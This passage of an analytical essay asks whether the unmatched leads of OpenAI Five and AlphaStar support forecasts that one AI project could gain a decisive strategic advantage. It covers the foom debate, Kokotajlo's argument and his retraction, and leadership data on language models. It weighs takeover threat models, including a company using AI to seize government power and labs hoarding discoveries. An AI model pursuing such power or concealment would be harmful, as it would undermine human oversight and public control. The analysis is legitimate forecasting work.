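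Low reward also doesn't explain why StarCraft II attracted three companies and Dota 2 attracted none. A second success in Dota 2 would surely have brought at least as much attention, because the game had such a large audience and so much prize money. The main difference was how much help a new team could get. Blizzard had released research tools and a large collection of human games, and DeepMind had published pseudocode. StarCraft also had an established research community, which had held a yearly competition between programs for almost a decade. Oriol Vinyals, who co-led AlphaStar, was on the team that won the first competition in 2010. A newcomer to StarCraft could therefore start further ahead and find more researchers who would care about a modest improvement.

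This suggests that the low reward and the amount of engineering combined to deter other teams. A company will accept a year of extra engineering if a second success is worth a great deal, but the same year can be enough to deter everyone if it is worth little. In StarCraft II, the available tools seem to have reduced the work enough for a few companies to attempt it, at least for one race. In Dota 2, a team would have had to build most of the system itself for a similar reward. Tencent had both a stronger reason to build an agent for Honor of Kings and full access to the game.

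This explanation rests on only three games and a handful of companies, so it could easily be wrong. A large prize for a Dota 2 agent that can beat professionals with the full hero pool would be a good test. If several teams entered and one soon won, low reward was probably the main obstacle. If they entered and failed, the game is harder than OpenAI's success with 17 heroes suggested. The $500 that Malmö University offered in 2023 was far too little to test this.

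## What an unmatched result says about a decisive lead in AI

OpenAI Five has gone more than seven years without a known rival in Dota 2. People might expect more powerful AI to follow the same pattern, with one company building it first, the others never catching up, and the leader eventually able to impose its will on everyone else. How strongly OpenAI Five and AlphaStar support this forecast depends partly on how long their leads lasted.

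### How long the leads lasted

| Result | Public since | Comparable result by another team | Length of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AlphaStar (Protoss mirror matches, one map) | 24 January 2019 | SCC beats two professionals on 21 June 2020 | 17 months |
| Final AlphaStar (all three races, with a camera) | 30 October 2019 | None known | Almost 7 years so far |
| OpenAI Five in 17-hero Dota 2 | 13 April 2019 | None known | Almost 7½ years so far |
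| OpenAI Five, if a similar game counts | 13 April 2019 | Tencent's 40-hero agent starts its weekly games against professionals on 13 February 2020 | 10 months |

The length of each lead depends heavily on what counts as matching it. OpenAI Five's lead is seven and a half years if a rival has to play Dota 2, but only ten months if playing Honor of Kings also counts. Anyone who says that nobody has replicated the two programs is using the longer figure for both.

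The 17 months to SCC is the most useful of these figures because it comes from a team that was trying to match DeepMind's result. Inspir.ai started work when DeepMind made its announcement, so the figure is also roughly how long the work took. SCC isn't a perfect match, since it played a different race and acted faster.

ROA-Star, which probably matched the final AlphaStar in Protoss mirror matches, appeared four years after it. That gap doesn't show how long the problem takes to solve, because Tencent had other projects in the meantime and ROA-Star trained for only 50 days before it faced professionals.

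### Why seven years without a rival is weak evidence

The leads of OpenAI Five and the final AlphaStar have each lasted about seven years so far, and nobody knows when they will end. Statisticians call such observations right-censored, because they stop before the event of interest. For example, if a medical trial follows a patient for five years and she is still alive at the end, the researchers know that she survived for more than five years, but not how much longer she will live.

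The games are even weaker evidence than the trial. Each year a patient survives is informative because she could die on any day of the trial, whereas a lead can end only if somebody tries to close it. The length of a lead is the time until a serious attempt begins plus the time that attempt takes to succeed, and in Dota 2 no serious attempt seems to have begun.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose serious attempts begin at random, at an average rate of h a year, and each one succeeds after D years. The probability that a lead is still standing after t years, where t is more than D, is then

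e^(−h(t − D))

This is the chance that nobody started early enough to have finished by now. Take two hypotheses about OpenAI Five: that a rival would need only one year to match it, or that a rival would need ten. On the ten-year hypothesis, the lead is certain to survive seven and a half years, however many teams try. On the one-year hypothesis, its chance of surviving depends on how often they try:

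| Serious attempts | Chance that the lead survives 7.5 years if a rival needs one year | How strongly its survival favours ten years over one |
|---|---|---|
| One a year | 0.15% | About 670 to 1 |
| One every twenty years | 72% | About 1.4 to 1 |

Seven and a half years without a rival would be overwhelming evidence that a problem is hard if many teams were trying to solve it, but hardly any evidence if almost none were. Both cases are hypothetical, and real attempts can fail, but Dota 2 looks much more like the second. OpenAI Five's lead is uncontested, meaning that no other team with comparable means has tried to close it.

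### From a long lead to a decisive one

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages large enough for a project to "achieve complete world domination". The AI forecaster Kokotajlo, who quotes this definition in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), adds that a project could have this advantage without using it. Its leaders might be too cautious or too ethical to try, or they might try and fail.

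An argument from the two games to a decisive advantage would need four premises:

1. One team can pull far ahead of all the others.
2. Its rivals then fail to catch up.
3. They fail because they are unable to catch up, and not because they don't care.
4. The leader can turn its lead into power over its rivals.

This argument is a reconstruction, since nobody seems to have published a version based on OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Writers on decisive leads tend to take their examples from Go, the Industrial Revolution and nuclear weapons. In the forum post *tomasd's shortform*, tomasd noted that people who discuss superintelligence often mention how quickly DeepMind's later Go programs overtook AlphaGo, but say much less about OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. tomasd suggested this may be because the two systems reached the top without becoming vastly better than all humans.

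The argument fails if any one of the premises is false. Its conclusion could still be true for other reasons.

### Whether one team can pull far ahead

The best-known argument of this kind is about AlphaGo Zero, the version of AlphaGo that DeepMind presented in October 2017. It learned Go only by playing against itself, without any human games, and after three days it was far stronger than any person. In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the dangers of advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about whether a single AI system could rapidly outgrow the rest of the world, which they called "foom". Their exchange was later published as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) took AlphaGo Zero's progress as evidence for his side of this long dispute.

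As Yudkowsky recalls it, Hanson thought that a clever overall design mattered less than accumulated knowledge of each field and specialised components from many companies. No single laboratory should therefore get far ahead, because it would depend on what everyone else was making. But AlphaGo Zero was a simple program that played better without centuries of human knowledge about Go. If other companies couldn't build a similar program, Yudkowsky wrote, either they lacked Google's TPUs or DeepMind was unusually good at making existing ideas work.

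Hanson replied that computer science already had many simple tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as sorting lists, and that AlphaGo Zero had added one more. He doubted that one small system could outgrow everyone else across a range of tasks as broad as the world economy. He expected success across that range to require complicated combinations of many tools. In *How Different AGI Software*, an earlier post about AlphaGo, Hanson had already accepted that one firm can get ahead in one product with a small, secretive team. But he thought that big jumps were rare and that most of the value usually came from many small improvements.

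OpenAI Five and AlphaStar give some support to both Hanson and Yudkowsky. They fit Hanson's picture of a firm that leads in one product, and unlike AlphaGo Zero, both programs relied on human knowledge. AlphaStar needed human games throughout its training, while OpenAI's engineers chose rewards by hand and scripted item purchases. But OpenAI had expected to need new algorithms for Dota 2 and found that scaling up an existing one was enough. That is closer to Yudkowsky's view that a fairly simple design can achieve a lot.

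Yudkowsky's two explanations for why others might be unable to copy DeepMind, Google's chips and DeepMind's expertise, can also be tested against the StarCraft programs. Inspir.ai processed far fewer games than DeepMind and worked out many of the details before DeepMind published them, yet it caught up with the first AlphaStar in 17 months. DeepMind's advantages may well have slowed other companies down, but they didn't hold Inspir.ai back for long.

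### Two laboratories, each ahead in its own game

In early 2019, DeepMind led the world in StarCraft II and OpenAI led it in Dota 2, and both had used reinforcement learning and self-play on a huge scale.

OpenAI and DeepMind led in different games at about the same time, which makes it less likely that either had pulled far ahead in AI. If OpenAI led in Dota 2 because it was much better at reinforcement learning in general, DeepMind should have struggled with StarCraft II, a game of similar difficulty. It seems more likely that the two were about equally capable and that each led in the game it had chosen. If both had chosen Dota 2, the winner would probably have had a close rival, and its result would not now be described as unmatched.

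One complication is that the laboratories could learn from each other. OpenAI announced in June 2018 that its program had begun to beat amateur teams, which showed DeepMind that large-scale self-play could work in such a game. DeepMind's success therefore doesn't show that it would have done as well alone. Greg Brockman's remark that DeepMind at one point "had nothing" suggests that OpenAI may have been well ahead for a while. If so, DeepMind had closed most of the gap by January 2019.

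Second, there were only two laboratories, and both may have been far ahead of everyone else. This would fit a forecast in which a small group pulls away from the rest of the world but no member can dominate the others. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes the great powers after the Industrial Revolution this way. Any one of them could have conquered most of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not resisted.

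### Gradual progress and sudden wins

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has given a general reason to expect close rivals. In *Arguments about fast takeoff* (2018), he argued that a worse version of a technology is usually easier to build, and that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. Others would therefore already be using systems nearly as good by the time the leader finished. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern. He predicts a "slow takeoff", in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period (about 19% growth a year) before it first doubles within a single year, but *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he gave fast takeoff a chance of about one in three.

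In a chat published as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied to him that an earlier system can contain 95% of the technology and have almost none of the effect. His example was the first nuclear reactor, which was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did, but was no use to anyone at that point. He added that AlphaGo contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI, yet broke the trend in Go.

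OpenAI Five's record shows how both could be partly right. Between 9 and 23 August 2018, the program lost four of its five games. From October, it won all 12 of its listed games, against professional teams that included the world champions. Someone who followed only the matches would have seen a sudden jump, although the program had been improving through continuous training.

This is unsurprising under the Elo formula, which predicts that a player rated 200 points above its opponent wins 76% of games. A program that starts 200 points behind and gains a steady 100 points a month would go from losing about three-quarters of its games to winning about three-quarters of them in four months.

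Competitive games therefore exaggerate the value of being slightly better. The second-best team in a final gets the smaller prize, whereas a slightly worse AI programmer can still do most of the work of the best one. This makes the games a poor guide to AI's effect on the economy, where Christiano's argument seems strongest, but they may be a better guide to war. Kokotajlo also applies Elo ratings to countries, and guesses that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points above Poland, which implies that Germany had a 90% chance of winning. If military strength works this way, a moderate lead in technology could let one side win almost every time.

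### How long a lead would have to last

A leader wouldn't need its rivals to fail for seven years. Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that a much shorter lead could be enough, even if AI progress were gradual and spread among many companies. His argument went roughly like this:

1. At several points in the past 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier.
2. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as 30 years was then.
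3. A project could keep such a lead by hoarding its discoveries while continuing to use everyone else's published ones.

He estimated at least a 30% chance that a single project would get the opportunity to take over. To show how slowly secrets can spread, he noted that the Soviet Union took four more years to build a bomb even with spies inside the Manhattan Project.

On this argument, inspir.ai's success doesn't rule out a decisive lead. Seventeen months (1.4 years) is well within Kokotajlo's range, and a rival that takes that long to catch up may be too late if the leader can do something irreversible in the first 12 months.

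In 2021, however, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument's main step. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose a company has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival discovers 50 a year, so it is two years behind. If AI then makes both companies ten times faster, the rival discovers 500 a year and needs about ten weeks to find the same 100. To stay two years ahead, the leader would need 1,000 ideas that its rival lacks.

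Kokotajlo compared the companies to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. If every company keeps all its ideas secret, the distance between the cars grows, but they remain three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's progress comes from published work, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds shrinks dramatically. Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year lead during the twentieth century. He still thought a decisive advantage was possible, for example if 30% of the important research happened inside one company.

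OpenAI and DeepMind published most of their methods, so other groups could build on them. OpenAI held back its training system, and no rival to OpenAI Five followed in Dota 2, but Tencent could still use the published methods in another game.

A company that wanted a decisive advantage would presumably publish much less. How quickly inspir.ai and Tencent caught up is therefore evidence about leaders that share their methods. A secretive leader might keep its lead longer, though rivals would still learn something each time it showed what its systems could do.

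### Indifferent rivals and threatened ones

In Dota 2, the small rewards and the amount of engineering required explain the absence of rivals better than an inability to catch up does. No well-funded team is known to have made a full attempt and failed. The claim that rivals were unable to catch up is the weakest premise in the argument that an unmatched result shows a decisive lead.

More importantly, companies lost nothing by ignoring OpenAI Five, whereas a company or government that ignored a project on its way to a decisive advantage might lose everything. Rivals would therefore have a strong reason to spend heavily, recruit the leader's staff, steal its secrets or join forces with others. The slow response to OpenAI Five is weak evidence of how fast threatened rivals would move.

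Kokotajlo doubted that joining forces would be easy, because he thought AI research depended on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes it hard to share across a coalition. He also pointed out that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. Neither game provides evidence on this, since nobody formed a coalition to beat OpenAI or DeepMind.

The games provide no support for the premise that a lead gives power over rivals. OpenAI Five could play 17 heroes in one video game, and OpenAI could not use it to stop Tencent from training a similar agent. OpenAI benefited indirectly, through publicity, job applications and experience with very large training runs. Such benefits can help a leader stay ahead, and Kokotajlo lists the ability to attract talent and investment among the factors that lengthen a lead. But DeepMind was getting the same benefits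 from AlphaStar at the same time.

Christiano made a broader objection to Kokotajlo's argument when the two discussed it. He argued that a company has to pay for computers, energy and other companies' inventions by selling things, so if it keeps its best technology to itself, it earns less and eventually falls behind competitors that sell theirs. Kokotajlo answered that AI companies can go for years on investors' money. AlphaStar is a small example, because DeepMind built it without selling it to anyone. But AlphaStar's final training run cost a few million dollars at list prices, and a project aiming at world domination would need vastly more money, for longer.

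Christiano accepted that a major country might pull ahead technologically and then win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods as progress accelerates. Kokotajlo replied that small groups have often gained control of large ones. He imagined a company using AI to take over the US government through lobbying and activism, instead of fighting it. If that is realistic, the skills that matter most are persuasion and politics, which are very different from anything OpenAI Five or AlphaStar learned.

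### A field in which rivals do compete

Large language models provide better evidence about leads, because several rich companies are competing hard to outdo one another. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus took the lead in February 2024. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead then changed hands 17 times by the middle of 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

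Comparing seven weeks with seven years is misleading because the seven weeks come almost entirely from leads that have ended, while the leads of OpenAI Five and the final AlphaStar are censored, meaning that their ends have not been observed. A fairer comparison is with the 17 months that inspir.ai took to catch up with the first AlphaStar, which is still much longer than seven weeks.

The seven-week median also doesn't measure how long a rival company needs to catch up, because Epoch AI counts models, and a company's new model can replace its own older one at the top. If one company released a better model every seven weeks and its nearest rival always matched each one a year later, the median stay at the top would be seven weeks, even though the same company had led throughout. In fact, the lead passed from OpenAI to Anthropic and later back to OpenAI, but the count of 17 doesn't show how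 many of the changes were between companies.

The gap between countries is a more direct measure of catching up. Every model at the frontier of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Chinese companies had good reasons to try to catch up, and though the United States kept its lead, their delay was much shorter than one might have guessed from the years in which no one built a system comparable to OpenAI Five.

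These figures are evidence against the idea that a company that gets ahead in AI will normally stay ahead. GPT-4's year at the top looked impressive at the time, and it could have been used to support that idea, as could OpenAI Five's long record. Once other companies had made comparable efforts, the lead began to change hands every couple of months.

A company could still be further ahead than the index suggests. It may use a much better model internally before releasing it. It could also lead by a wide margin in one area that matters for power, such as finding weaknesses in software, while its overall score stays close to everyone else's. Hanson's distinction between a lead in one product and a lead across the economy applies here too, but a single product might be enough for a decisive lead if it were a powerful weapon.

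### If AI systems do the research

The most serious reply is that all of this evidence comes from a period when people did most of the research. Once AI systems can improve AI, the leader's systems might find methods that produce better systems, which would find better methods in turn, and its lead would grow faster and faster. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky argues that the history of ordinary technology is a poor guide partly because people have never been able to read and rewrite their own source code. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI that can do any remote job by about 2027. He thinks AI research by such systems would lead to superintelligence about a year later, which would give its owner a decisive military advantage.

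Neither game program is an example of this process. Self-play is also a feedback loop, since a better player provides better practice, but it improved only the program's play. OpenAI Five never corrected its own training or redesigned its own network, and engineers made the changes when the network had to be modified.

Kokotajlo's two cars help to show what automated research would change. If both companies follow the same path and keep everything secret, the follower stays the same number of weeks behind. The difference in what their systems can do depends on how much progress fits into those weeks. If ability, on some suitable scale, doubles every d weeks, then a leader that is L weeks ahead is better by a factor of

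2^(L/d)

With a lead of seven weeks and a doubling time of a year, the leader is 10% ahead. If the doubling time falls to one week, the same lead makes the leader 128 times better, so even a short lead might be decisive.

This revives part of the argument that Kokotajlo withdrew. A commenter on his review asked whether a decisive advantage might depend on the lead in ideas rather than time, and he accepted that this might be the better model. But the example assumes that no ideas leak. If ideas continue to spread and the leader makes only a small share of the discoveries, its lead in weeks will shrink as everyone speeds up. The average gap between American and Chinese models is seven months, and progress that takes seven months today would take only three weeks at ten times the pace. Whether the leader gains on balance depends on how many of the important discoveries it makes and how well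 it can keep them secret.

Automated research could also help the followers directly. *Parker Whitfill's quick takes* gives a counterexample to the claim, which Whitfill attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, that self-improving AI could secure America's lead over China. Suppose OpenAI uses GPT-6 to build GPT-7, and GPT-7 to build GPT-8. A competitor with access to GPT-8 could use it to build GPT-9 without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8, and OpenAI might lose its lead.

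OpenAI could try to prevent this by banning competitors from using GPT-8 for research, or by not releasing it. A ban might be hard to enforce, and if OpenAI kept the model private, it would lose the income that Christiano considers essential. A company with enough money from investors or a government could afford to keep its model private for a while, though, and the competitor would then have to use an older one. Whitfill's example is a good reason to doubt that automated research must favour the leader, but it applies only while leaders sell access to their best systems.

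It is also unclear how much AI will speed up research. According to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the philosopher expects a gradual process in which thousands of researchers and AI systems work together. Coding may not be what limits progress, because researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, notice the important problems and invent new designs. Progress might flatten off even if AI could do all of this.

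If automated research favours the leader, one sign would be the best models staying on top of Epoch AI's index for longer. But this could be easy to miss, because a company with a rapidly growing lead might stop releasing its best models and so seem to be falling behind on a public index. In Kokotajlo's scenario, the leading companies "go quiet" early on and keep their discoveries to themselves.
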